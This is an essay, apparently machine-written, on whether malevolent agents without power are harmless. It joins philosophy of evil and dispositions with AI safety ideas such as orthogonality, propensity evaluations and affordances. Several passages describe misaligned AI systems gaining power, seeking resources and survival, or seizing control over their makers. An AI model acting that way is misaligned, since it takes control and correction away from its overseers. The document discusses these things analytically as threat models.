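# Whether a malevolent agent without power is harmless, and when an AI's values matter

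## The claim that without power there is no harm

Moral philosophers have long asked whether bad values are harmless in someone who cannot act on them, and the question now comes up in debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The simplest answer is that an agent that hates everyone but can do nothing harms no one, so only capable agents need good values. On this view, AI developers could put off working on a system's values as long as it lacks the ability or access to hurt anyone.

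The answer runs together three claims about an agent with terrible values and no power:

- The agent does no harm.
- The agent poses no danger.
- The agent's values do not matter.

A man in a locked cell is determined to make his brother suffer. He has no phone, no visitors and no friends outside, and his brother knows nothing about it. The man does no harm tonight, because nobody is worse off for his wanting this. Whether he is dangerous depends on other things, such as when his sentence ends and how good the lock is. Whether his values matter is a further question. A parole board will want to know about them well before he can act on them, and some people would think it bad to want your brother to suffer even if nothing ever came of it.

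The step from "no harm" to "no danger" assumes that the agent's lack of power will last. Concluding that its values do not matter requires a further assumption, that values matter only through the harm they might lead to. One can accept either assumption and reject the other. A prison governor may doubt the lock and have no opinion on the prisoner's soul, while a priest may trust the lock and still worry about the soul. The philosopher Stanley Benn's example of a paralysed hater raises the priest's worry, because the hater cannot act at all.

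### Values, and the ways they can be bad

An agent's values are the things it aims at or prefers, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. The prisoner wants his brother's suffering for its own sake, but he wants a key only because it would help him cause that suffering. Writers on AI usually call these final and instrumental goals, as Häggström does in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

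A malevolent agent wants others to be worse off, either for its own sake or for the pleasure of it. The prisoner is malevolent, but a man who wanted only the family inheritance, and would be just as happy to get it without hurting anyone, would not be. An indifferent agent gives other people's welfare no weight but has no wish to hurt them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, which would make it indifferent to people.

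A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence, such as when a trading system tries to do what its owners want but loses money because it misjudged a share price. The difference is roughly that between an employee who steals from the company and one who gives a bad presentation, though Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to draw the line.

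Worries about AI are mostly about indifference and misalignment rather than hatred, but malevolence is still a useful test because it is the extreme case. If even an agent that hates people does no harm without power, then neither does one that only wants to count grains of sand. However, if hatred is bad in itself, even without power, it doesn't follow that a faulty grid controller is also bad in itself.

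### Inclination, ability and access

A propensity is how likely a system is to act in a given way when it can. The forum essay *thinking about propensity evaluations* takes an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, could produce harmful or discriminatory text but usually refused politely.

Capability is what a system can do with the right means and access. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin, on which a machine-learning system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability it has never used, just as a locksmith who has never burgled a house is still capable of burgling one.

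Anyone who wants to measure inclination therefore has to separate it from ability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, every task comes with an acceptable tool and a harmful one, and either would finish the job, so inability can't explain a model's choice of the harmful tool. Because heavily safety-trained models rarely choose it in a neutral setting, the tests also put the models under pressure to take a shortcut. *PropensityBench* defines propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions "if empowered", which assumes that the inclination can exist before the power does. Someone who thinks an AI's values can be dealt with later can accept this, but has to treat the inclination as unimportant for now.

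Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For a system with capability θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets its steepness. More capability always helps. When θ is a propensity instead, they multiply two such curves:

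A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Success is now likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The 50% gamble has the highest expected value, 15 dollars. A reckless agent chooses the 1% chance of 500 dollars and an over-cautious one takes the certain 10 dollars, though both may calculate the expected values correctly.

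The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and found that propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as a preference for red over blue or a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, so the result is not direct evidence about malice. But it is a reason to measure propensity as well as capability.

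Opportunity is the access, tools, permissions and circumstances that let a system use a capability. Policy texts often call these "affordances". Examples in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) include internet access, permission to run code and the chance to prompt other AI systems. A system's capabilities limit what it could do, and its affordances partly determine how much of that it can do in practice.

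An agent's power is its capability together with its opportunity, or what it can bring about in its actual situation. A safe-cracker in an empty cell lacks the power to rob a safe for lack of opportunity, and a toddler next to an unguarded safe lacks it for lack of capability. Formally, an agent's influence on others is the gap between the best and the worst it can do for them.

The two ingredients affect each other. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor whose client keeps him away from the company bank account. This works only while Bob isn't skilled enough to hack into it. If he improves, he may gain access, and the client may not find out.

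Harm is making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, as the grid controller does when it leaves a town in the dark. Danger is a real chance of future harm, whether or not any harm has happened. If two airliners pass within twenty metres of each other, the people who run the airport will want to know why, even though nobody was injured. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models, defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

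The Code also sorts the sources of large-scale risk into capabilities (such as skill at cyberattacks), propensities (such as misalignment with human values) and affordances (such as access to tools). But the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", and the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. A weak model with appalling propensities therefore falls outside these particular rules. That comes close to writing "only capable agents need good values" into law, although a regulator might draw the line there for practical reasons and still think a weak model's values matter.

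### Whether values and capability can come apart

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so great ability need not bring good values. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for effective plans can serve any goal, so the planning that shortens a hospital's waiting list would also help a poisoner choose a reservoir. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral truths. Even if such truths would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan very well and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that giving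 a superintelligent agent some particular goal might be hard in practice.

Some critics deny that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects as highly unrealistic the story of a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth, people included, into paperclips. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about organisms, but a value-laden intelligence can still have values that are bad for others, as a wolf's are for sheep.

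Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, which depends on whether a generally intelligent machine would reflect on its final goals as well as on the means to them. Häggström replies that a machine needs only a high enough level of instrumental intelligence to maximise paperclips, so it could be dangerous without whatever else general intelligence might include.

This section needs only a modest version of the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak reading, on which nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong reading. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, and argues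 that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. If the weak reading is true, very able agents with bad values are possible, whether or not anyone is likely to build one, and it makes sense to ask when their values start to matter.

Opportunity further weakens the link between intelligence and power. A lock takes away a man's power without affecting his mind, and a careless administrator can give a system far more access than its job requires. So even if high intelligence guaranteed good values, an agent of ordinary intelligence could still have bad values and too much access.

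### Where people agree and where they don't

Setting good or bad values against little or much power gives four combinations.

| | Little power | Much power |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Does little harm and little good. People agree on this. | Could do great good. People dispute whether an AI should have values of its own at all. |
| Bad values | Does little or no harm for now. People dispute whether it is dangerous and whether its values matter. | Could do enormous harm. People agree on this, but not on how likely such an agent is. |

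A weak agent with good values worries no one, and the debate centers on powerful agents with bad values. In the standard argument for AI catastrophe, as set out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, superhuman systems with bad motives take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that the paperclip version of this story is unrealistic, which is compatible with thinking that such a machine would be a disaster.

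Some people would not welcome a powerful agent even if it had good values. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms argues that the only safe design for a very capable AI is one that defers entirely to its human operators, willingly lets them modify it and has no views about how the world ought to be. He points out that philosophers haven't settled what good values are, and that machine learning gives its users very little insight into what drives the resulting system. Carlsmith makes the related but milder point that a house-cleaning robot can be perfectly well aligned without knowing, let alone sharing, its owner's politics.

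The plain argument is about the remaining case, bad values with little power. It has some merit. Carlsmith observes that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of less capable systems, and that such systems have more reason to cooperate because they would struggle to get or keep power. But an agent can gain power while its values stay the same. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an AI model, includes a warning that unsafe propensities could lead to more severe and widespread harm when combined with wide deployment and greater autonomy. The agent may also want more power, since, as Bostrom argues, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal.

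Part of the disagreement is about which agent to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an "omnipotence test": an advanced AI should stay safe even if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. The prisoner fails this test even while locked up. Carlsmith would rather ask how the actual system, with its actual capabilities, responds to the situations it could physically meet. He calls it a red flag if the system would seize power over its makers in some of those situations, but he ultimately cares about how it behaves in the ones that arise. He also doubts that there is a single well-defined "omnipotent" version of an ordinary agent, such as his mother's dog. That seems fair about the dog, but it is less helpful with the prisoner, who would need only a key to become dangerous.

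## Whether someone can be evil and harm no one

In his article *Wickedness* (1985), Stanley Benn describes a man who is fully conscious and rational but completely paralysed and unable to speak. He spends his life hating everyone around him, enjoying their misfortunes and dwelling on malignant fantasies. A prisoner who hates his brother could go and find him if someone let him out, but Benn's man could not act on his hatred even if he were free to leave. Barry, in *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, quotes Benn's verdict that the paralysed man would be "a wicked person who did no wrong at all".

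If Benn is right, bad values can make someone a bad person without making anyone else worse off. Philosophers have responded with similar cases and with several theories of evil, and some of the theories conflict with his view.

### Other people who hurt nobody

The hater in Benn's case has no means of acting. He can't hit anyone, insult a nurse, or persuade a visitor to do something nasty for him.

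Daniel Haybron adds two people who still have some use of their bodies. One is a hateful, mean-spirited coward who never does anything wrong because he is terrified of divine punishment. The other is a mean spirit who has grown too old to do much. Unlike the paralysed man's illness, which is bad luck, the coward's fear is part of his character, though it isn't much to his credit, since he only wants to avoid punishment. The old man is the most ordinary of the three. He may have been spiteful for decades, and it would be odd if physical decline made him a better person.

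Colin McGinn holds that an evil person is one who takes pleasure in other people's pain. Barry builds on this view by imagining a sadist, sedated and in restraints, who watches endless images of torture and enjoys all of it. The case alludes to *A Clockwork Orange*. Benn's hater also wishes people ill, but the sadist might have no wishes about the people on the screen, so the case tests whether enjoyment alone is enough to make someone evil.

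*The Concept of Evil* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a voyeur, Alex, who is free to move. Alex enjoys watching Carol suffer terribly but didn't cause her suffering, and Carol doesn't know that anyone is enjoying it. This case adds a real victim and an action, watching. It works best if Alex couldn't have helped Carol, because leaving her to suffer would otherwise be a separate wrong.

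Barry doubts that anyone could be as cruel as these cases require and still be content only to watch. Such a person would have to refuse to move an inch to press a button that prolonged the suffering he enjoys, which Barry finds hard to imagine. He may be too quick here, since many people enjoy watching things they would never do. But most of them hold back because of some scruple, and a man with scruples about hurting people is not obviously evil. It is harder to believe that a crueller voyeur would only watch.

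Barry's *Wickedness Redux* also describes a Satan who believes he is battering the Yucatán peninsula with hurricanes and relishes the horror. He is actually sending gentle rain onto dry fields, which leaves the farmers better off. He still seems evil, even though he is neither restrained like the sadist nor idle like the voyeur.

### Evil acts and evil people

Philosophers who write about these cases usually use "evil" narrowly, for only the morally worst acts and people. Toothaches and hurricanes are not evil in this sense, because only moral agents can be evil.

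Most of these philosophers think that an evil act has to cause or allow serious harm. Claudia Card defines evils as reasonably foreseeable, intolerable harms that inexcusable wrongs produce. A harm is intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the victim's own point of view. Severe suffering can do this, and so can a lack of food or of all human company. John Kekes requires serious and excessive harm, and in earlier work he explains serious harm as harm that interferes with someone's functioning as a full agent. Hacker (2024), in *Badness, Wickedness, Evil and the Death of the Soul*, similarly describes the central cases as deliberately inflicting death, severe injury or extreme suffering on the innocent without adequate warrant. By any of these standards, Benn's hater has done nothing evil, because he has never acted.

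Failed attempts are a problem for this view. If a man tries to blow up a room full of people and the police stop him in time, some philosophers would say he did something evil but harmed nobody. Some would say the same about Alex. Stephen de Wijze would say it about someone who tortures and kills a lifelike robot, knowing that it isn't conscious.

One reply is that these examples confuse evil acts with evil people. Todd Calder argues that a failed attempt seems evil because it is a sign of an evil character, and a defender of the harm requirement can say the same about the voyeur and the robot torturer. That seems right about the robot torturer but is less convincing about the bomber, who put real people at risk.

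The reply does show that someone can hold that evil acts require harm and still agree with Benn about the hater. Card, whose theory centers on harm, warns that "evil people need not be evildoers". McGinn's *The Uniformity of Evil* defines evil acts by the intentional destruction of the good, but McGinn's account of evil character is about pleasure and requires no destruction.

Kekes thinks evil people are regular sources of evil, so Benn's hater, who causes none, would not count as evil. This view easily explains why evil people deserve our harshest condemnation. But Luke Russell objects that a killer who broods for years and then murders a dozen people in an afternoon could surely be evil, even though he has not done evil regularly.

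Russell counts someone as evil if she is disposed to do evil, meaning that she is very likely to do it when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring her. He includes that condition because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many ordinary people gave what they took to be dangerous electric shocks because a researcher told them to. Russell doesn't want to call most of humanity evil on that evidence. Barry also defines evil people by their disposition to do evil, and he counts Benn's hater among them because paralysis stops the hater from acting on that disposition but doesn't remove it.

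Other philosophers think bad feelings or motives are enough to make someone evil. In *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, Barry reports McGinn's thought experiment about two kinds of creature. The "G-beings" feel pleasure at each other's pleasure and pain at each other's pain. The "E-beings" feel pain at each other's pleasure and pleasure at each other's pain. McGinn uses the E-beings as his model of an evil character.

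This account can count someone as evil who isn't and miss someone who is. If John can't help enjoying other people's pain, but is horrified by this and wishes he could stop, he seems to deserve pity. A driver who routinely runs people over because he doesn't care about them may feel nothing when he does it. Barry gives the example of Dennis Rader, who tortured and killed his victims. Rader would hardly have become a better man if he had grown bored but kept killing.

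Calder looks at desires instead. He thinks someone is evil if they regularly tend to want other people to suffer significant harm for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it and doing the harm would be worse than doing neither. A surgeon who wants to take out a patient's eye to stop a cancer has a worthy goal. The prisoner's goal is unworthy because he wants his brother to suffer for the satisfaction of it, and the satisfaction and the suffering together are worse than neither.

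*Consistency of Character and the Character of Evil* (Haybron 2002) distinguishes theories on which evil people have some bad trait to an extreme degree from theories on which they are bad through and through, with "no good side". Haybron favours the second kind and judges people by both their feelings and their motives. If Benn's hater secretly adored one of his nurses and wanted her to be happy, he might not be evil in Haybron's sense. Critics reply with the example of Bob, who often tortures children for fun but is genuinely kind to the elderly. Most people would call Bob evil despite that kindness.

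A cruel woman stranded alone on an island for years may be so busy finding food that she no longer has cruel thoughts, but they would return at once if a victim washed up on the beach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this castaway is still evil, and that we should therefore consider what people are disposed to feel and want, not just their present feelings and desires. Unlike Benn's hater, who has cruel thoughts but can't act on them, the castaway can act but doesn't have the thoughts because she is alone. A lack of opportunity can evidently hide bad values even from the person who has them. Hacker quotes George Eliot's remark that cruelty needs no motive outside itself and "only requires an opportunity".

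### Why condemn a desire that hurts nobody

"Evil" is about the worst thing one can call a person, so it may seem excessive to use it for desires that have no effect. Card leaves perpetrators' motives out of her definition because she wants a theory of evil to help relieve victims' suffering, and Benn's hater has no victims.

Julia Driver's theory of virtue and vice suggests one reply. Hartman and Bronson explain in *Consequentialism and Virtue* that, for Driver, a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces more good than not in the actual world, and a vice is the reverse. A trait is judged by its results across everyone who has it, not just by its results in one person. The hater's malice is therefore a vice even if it harms no one, because malice in general does a lot of damage. In the same way, smoking is unhealthy even if a particular lifelong smoker never gets sick from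 it.

On this account, the badness of the hater's malice depends on what other malicious people do. Driver accepts that a trait can be a virtue in one setting and not in another, and suggests that aggression may have been one in ancient times. So if every malicious person were paralysed, malice would do no harm, and by her definition it would not be a vice. Calder (2007), in *Against Consequentialist Theories of Virtue and Vice*, objects that such theories make malice a virtue and benevolence a vice in some circumstances. For example, on these theories spite would be a virtue if spiteful people's plots always backfired and made their victims rich. He also objects that the theories do not describe what malice is like in itself.

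Some evidence supports Driver. Hartman and Bronson cite a study by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely in which people without philosophical training, when deciding whether a trait was a virtue, cared more about whether it produced good than about the intentions behind it. But the finding is about virtues, and vices may be different. A man who always tries to hurt people and always bungles it still seems cruel, even though a man who always tries to help and always makes things worse may lack some of what we want from a kind person.

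The other reply is that judgements of character are about what goes on inside a person, so whether anyone was hurt is irrelevant. Benn's own account of wickedness allows for this. As Barry reports it, a wicked person must be disposed "to act, or respond" in accordance with evil maxims, and a paralysed man can still respond by gloating. Someone who thinks that only harm matters will reject this reply's premise, but they still have to explain the case of the deluded Satan, whose actions actually have excellent results.

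Hacker distinguishes how much evil a person has done from how evil he is. Someone who murders two infants for fun has done more evil than someone who murders one, but he isn't twice as evil. Hacker's examples are people who have done something terrible, and he doesn't apply the distinction to someone who has done nothing. But given this distinction, we can't conclude that Benn's hater isn't evil just because he has done no evil.

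### Kant's powerless good will and its opposite

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines someone who has a good will but, because of bad luck or few natural gifts, no ability to carry out its purposes. Kant thinks that even if this person's greatest efforts achieved nothing, the good will would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself.

It is natural to think that a bad will would likewise keep its full badness. Someone who accepts that a paralysed saint is still a saint, but denies that Benn's hater is wicked, needs to explain the difference. Barry defends a similar symmetry, holding that extremely vicious traits are enough to make a person evil, just as extremely virtuous ones are enough to make a saint. Russell rejects the full symmetry because evil people can be brave and loyal, whereas he thinks a saint must be admirable in every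 respect. But his objection concerns how much of an evil person's character must be bad, and it gives no reason to think that wickedness needs power when saintliness does not.

Kant adds that a good will is more than a wish, because someone who has it uses every means they control. The same should be true of a bad will. A prisoner who tries the door every night to get at his brother has a bad will, but one who only daydreams about his brother's death may just have a nasty wish. Benn describes the hater's ill wishes and fantasies, but doesn't make clear whether he also has a bad will. Since the hater has no means to use, that can only depend on what he has resolved to do if he recovers.

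Kant's theory of evil also separates evil from harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thinks the worst kind of human will puts self-love above the moral law. A person with such a will may never do anything wrong, because honesty may happen to serve his interests. On this view, someone who tells the truth for the sake of his reputation is as evil as someone who tortures for fun. Most contemporary writers think this is wrong. Kant also denies that human beings can do wrong just because it is wrong, which he thinks only a devil could do. He would presumably say that Benn's hater is moved by self-love, because he enjoys gloating.

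### Enjoying other people's pain

*Value Theory* (Hurka 2014) distinguishes the theory of the right, which covers whether actions are right or wrong, from the theory of value, which covers whether states of affairs are good or evil in themselves. The hater has done nothing wrong, but his enjoyment of other people's misery might still be an evil, in the sense that the world is worse for containing it.

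G. E. Moore thought that someone can be evil and harm no one. He tested whether something is good or evil in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone. In *The Ideal* (Moore, 1903), he imagines a universe of minds wholly occupied by cruelty in its worst form, with no hope that they will ever think or feel anything else. He concludes that such a universe would be far worse than none. Since the cruelty has nothing else to affect, it must be bad in itself and not only because of what it leads to.

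Moore argues that the delight these minds take in pain is bad in itself, apart from the pain. If we keep the amount of pain the same and increase the delight, things seem to get worse, which would be strange if only the pain mattered. He also thinks that cruelty is just as odious when the pain is imaginary. On that view, the deluded Satan's delight in his hurricanes is as bad in itself as it would be if the hurricanes were real.

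Moore treats hatred of what is good a little differently, because he thinks it is worse if the hated thing exists and the hater knows it. So it is worse to hate a kind neighbour than an imaginary kind person, even if the neighbour never notices. Hating a good person and also delighting in their pain is worse than doing either alone.

Hurka (2001), in *Vices as Higher-level Evils*, turns the idea into a system, in which virtues and vices are good and bad attitudes to other goods and evils. In a simple version, pleasure is good and pain is evil, and four further rules cover attitudes:

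- Pleasure in something good is good.
- Pleasure in something evil is evil.
- Pain at something good is evil.
- Pain at something evil is good.

The rules also apply to attitudes about other attitudes. Carol's pain is evil, so Alex's pleasure in it is evil. If a friend of Alex's is delighted by that pleasure, the delight is evil too, but if the friend is upset by it, that is good. Neither Alex's pleasure nor the friend's reaction makes Carol's pain any worse.

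Hurka's rules also don't settle whether Alex's pleasure makes the world worse overall. It is good as a pleasure and evil as pleasure in pain, and the answer depends on which counts for more. Moore, by contrast, thinks that adding pleasure to a cruel state of mind always makes the whole worse. The two also seem to disagree about days when the hater is miserable because everyone around him is happy. By Hurka's rules, his misery is a further evil because it is pain at something good. Moore thinks that adding pain to a hateful state of mind makes it better as a whole, and he uses this to defend retributive punishment.

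Hurka calls malice a pure vice and callousness a vice of indifference, so people can be bad in themselves by not caring as well as by hating. Whether this applies to Bostrom's sand-counting machine is much less clear. If the machine has no feelings, it takes no pleasure in anyone's pain, and its indifference may be like a lawnmower's, which isn't callousness.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain have value for their own sake, have to disagree with Moore. If every pleasure is good, a universe of sadists enjoying imaginary torture is better than no universe at all. Most people find that hard to believe, but Fletcher argues that our intuitions about malicious pleasure might be misleading. One reason could be that in real life we should keep away from people who enjoy others' pain, and that reaction may be hard to set aside when we imagine an otherwise empty universe. Moore's comparison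 of more and less delight has the same weakness, since people who enjoy others' pain more are probably more likely to cause it. His argument is still the most direct one for thinking that harmless malice is bad, but the intuition behind it may partly be a sense of danger.

Law (2007) argues in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* that malicious pleasure is good for the person who feels it. He could be right even if Moore is right that such pleasure makes the world worse, because something can be good for Alex and bad overall.

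### Whether hatred wrongs the person hated

The prisoner's brother knows nothing about the hatred and is no worse off for it. But you can wrong someone without harming them. A lodger who reads your letters and puts them back exactly as they were has wronged you, even if you never find out and nothing comes of it. The lodger did something, though, so the example leaves open whether an attitude alone can wrong someone.

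Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) that a belief can wrong the person it is about. In their main example, someone with a history of alcohol problems gets through a party without drinking, but a colleague spills wine on their sleeve. At home their spouse smells the wine and concludes they have been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think the belief itself wrongs the person who stayed sober, apart from anything the spouse does because of it.

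If beliefs can wrong people, it seems hatred could too. The spouse can at least cite the smell of wine as evidence. The prisoner has no such defense for wanting his brother to suffer, because that desire isn't an attempt to get the facts right.

Critics such as David Enoch and Levi Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongs*, deny that a belief can itself wrong someone. A common worry is that people don't choose their beliefs and so can't owe it to anyone to have different ones. Another is that the wrong might lie in something close to the belief, such as jumping to conclusions or giving someone a cold look. Both worries also apply to hatred. The prisoner may be unable to stop hating his brother, although he could probably spend less time dwelling on it.

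The example is also easier than the prisoner's case because the person who stayed sober can see what the spouse thinks, while the brother never finds out about the hatred. If he found out after thirty years, he might well feel that he had been wronged all along. That is some evidence that the hatred wronged him, but he might equally be reacting to what could have happened if the lock had failed.

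How close the two people are may matter too. A woman whose husband secretly despises her has a worse marriage than she thinks, and some would say her life is worse for it even if he is always charming. This is much harder to believe about a stranger's hatred.

Benn's argument doesn't require that hating people wrongs them. If hatred does wrong people, his description of the case is mistaken, because the paralysed man would be wronging everyone around him all day.

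### Badness and danger

On most of these accounts a person can be morally bad without any power, so a harmless agent may still have objectionable values. Kekes's account is an exception, and Driver's makes the badness depend on what similar people do elsewhere. But whether an agent is bad in this way is no guide to how dangerous it is. Moore finds cruelty bad in itself by imagining a universe where it can have no consequences, whereas danger depends entirely on possible consequences. The motorist who runs people over without feeling anything is far more dangerous than Benn's hater, and so were many of Milgram's ordinary volunteers when an experimenter told them to hurt someone. Even two equally malicious people can differ in how dangerous they are. Haybron's coward might lose his faith next week and act on his malice, but his old man won't regain the strength to act on his.

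## Whether an agent that is prevented from acting is still dangerous

A guard dog on a chain can't hurt anyone who stays out of reach, but most people would still call it dangerous. They are describing what the dog tends to do, which philosophers call a disposition. Benn's paralysed hater may be dangerous in the same way if he still has a disposition to hurt people, but he may have lost that disposition along with the use of his limbs and kept only the hatred.

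The simplest theory of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis:

A thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C held.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed the theory that something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way under certain conditions. On this theory, sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if it were in water, and a hater who would just lie there however much someone provoked him isn't disposed to hurt anyone.

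Most philosophers now reject the theory because of cases like a fragile vase in bubble wrap. The vase wouldn't break if someone dropped it, so the theory implies that it isn't disposed to break. But it is still fragile, which is why it needs the wrapping. In the same way, a poison is still deadly even if someone takes it with an antidote. Philosophers say that the bubble wrap and the antidote "mask" these dispositions, meaning that they block them without removing them.

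C. B. Martin found a different problem. He imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when something is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct electricity if you touched it. A reversed device makes a live wire go dead just before anyone touches it. People can be like these wires. A mild clerk who has no malice yet can be dangerous if he would turn cruel as soon as he got some authority. A man who has dreamed for years of hitting his father may be harmless, despite his malice, if his anger would disappear when his father opened the door.

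### Barry's reply to Benn

Benn's case of the paralysed hater seems to show that someone can be evil without being disposed to do evil. Barry thinks it seems to show this only if we assume the simple conditional analysis. Anyone can construct such a case by describing a depraved person and adding something that stops them from acting. But paralysis doesn't remove the hater's malice, just as bubble wrap doesn't make a glass less fragile. Barry says the same about Haybron's God-fearing coward. Both men are still disposed to do evil, but something blocks the disposition.

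Barry also applies the idea in reverse, suggesting that many people who took part in genocides had fairly decent characters, which their situation masked. The idea then looks a little too convenient, because it can treat both a cruel man's good behaviour and a decent man's cruelty as masks. We need some independent evidence of a person's character. Benn tells us what his hater is like, but with a real person we would have to rely on what he did before he was paralysed, or what he still tries to do.

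### A disposition or only a wish

Some philosophers still defend the simple conditional analysis. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the wrapped vase is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its wrapping. By the same reasoning, the hater is only disposed to hurt people who provoke him while he can move. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that, if Choi were right, it would be hard to see why so many people have found the counterexamples convincing. The choice between the two descriptions matters little for judging danger, because both sides agree that the vase would survive a fall today and would break in one tomorrow if somebody unwrapped it.

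David Lewis revised the theory instead. On his version, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it has an intrinsic property (roughly, one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that would join with C to cause M if C held and the thing kept the property for long enough. This deals with the live wire that goes dead, because the wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons. But it doesn't obviously help with the vase, which would keep its molecular structure throughout the fall and still not break. It doesn't help Barry either, since the hater could keep all his hatred and still not move.

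A more serious problem for Barry is that the hater's paralysis is a fact about his own body and may be permanent. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird argue that if an agent has intrinsic and relatively permanent dispositions against following a rule, these don't merely mask a disposition to follow it. *Unfinkable dispositions* similarly argues that a disposition can't have an intrinsic antidote. Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, think that masks can be intrinsic.

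Bubble wrap is separate from the vase and can be removed. If a glassmaker toughened the glass so that it survived any fall, nobody would still call the vase fragile. A severed spinal cord seems more like toughened glass than bubble wrap.

Barry could answer that only the man's character matters, and that his spine isn't part of it. He suggests in a note that a disposition may be only masked if whatever frustrates it lies outside the person's character. That helps with the hater, but it makes the coward harder to explain, because fear is part of a coward's character. If the fear is also lasting, it seems to follow from Handfield and Bird's reasoning that the coward isn't disposed to do evil at all, although he would like to. So Barry's reply seems to work less well for the coward, who is the more dangerous of the two.

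A disposition to try to hurt people is different from a disposition to succeed. A snake that has lost its venom may still strike at people, but it is no longer disposed to poison them. The hater may be like the snake. If he would try to hurt people as soon as he could move, he has more than a wish, and that is probably enough for Barry, who is judging character. But the hater is dangerous only if his attempts would have some chance of working.

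### Danger and surroundings

Many philosophers have thought that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that two exact duplicates governed by the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker considered a possible exception. His key is disposed to open his front door, but it would lose that disposition if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would not change. Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions are extrinsic in this way, including weight, visibility and vulnerability.

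"Dangerous" seems to belong on McKitrick's list. Suppose the prisoner hates his brother and nobody else. If the brother dies, the prisoner is no longer dangerous, although he hasn't changed and may not know about the death. If the prison instead hires the brother as a cook, the prisoner becomes much more dangerous.

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) rejects McKitrick's definition. He argues that his own is simpler and fits better with the usual definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". He also appeals to the intuition that an object would keep a disposition even if nothing else existed. Someone who agrees with him could say that Shoemaker's key is still disposed to open locks of the old kind, and that the prisoner is still disposed to attack his brother if they ever meet.

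That seems right about malice, which Moore also imagined in an otherwise empty universe. But a poison in an empty universe endangers nobody. Danger depends on what else is around, whichever side is right about dispositions in general. A prison governor can therefore make a prisoner less dangerous by buying a better lock, without improving him. But examining only the prisoner, however thoroughly, won't show how dangerous he is.

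### Four kinds of block

To judge how dangerous a blocked agent is, we can ask how easily the block could end, who could end it, and whether the agent can work on ending it. Answering these questions is more useful for this purpose than settling the theory of dispositions.

| What stops the agent | How it could end | Who could end it | Can the agent work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent incapacity (the paralysed hater) | A new treatment, or a mistaken prognosis | Doctors | No |
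| Restraint (the prisoner) | Escape, a guard's mistake, or release | Guards, courts, accomplices or the prisoner | Yes |
| Fear (the coward) | Loss of faith, or a belief that he can escape punishment | The coward, or anyone who persuades him | Yes, if he wants to |
| Lack of opportunity (the castaway with no victims) | A ship arrives | Anyone who lands | Yes, by lighting a fire or building a raft |

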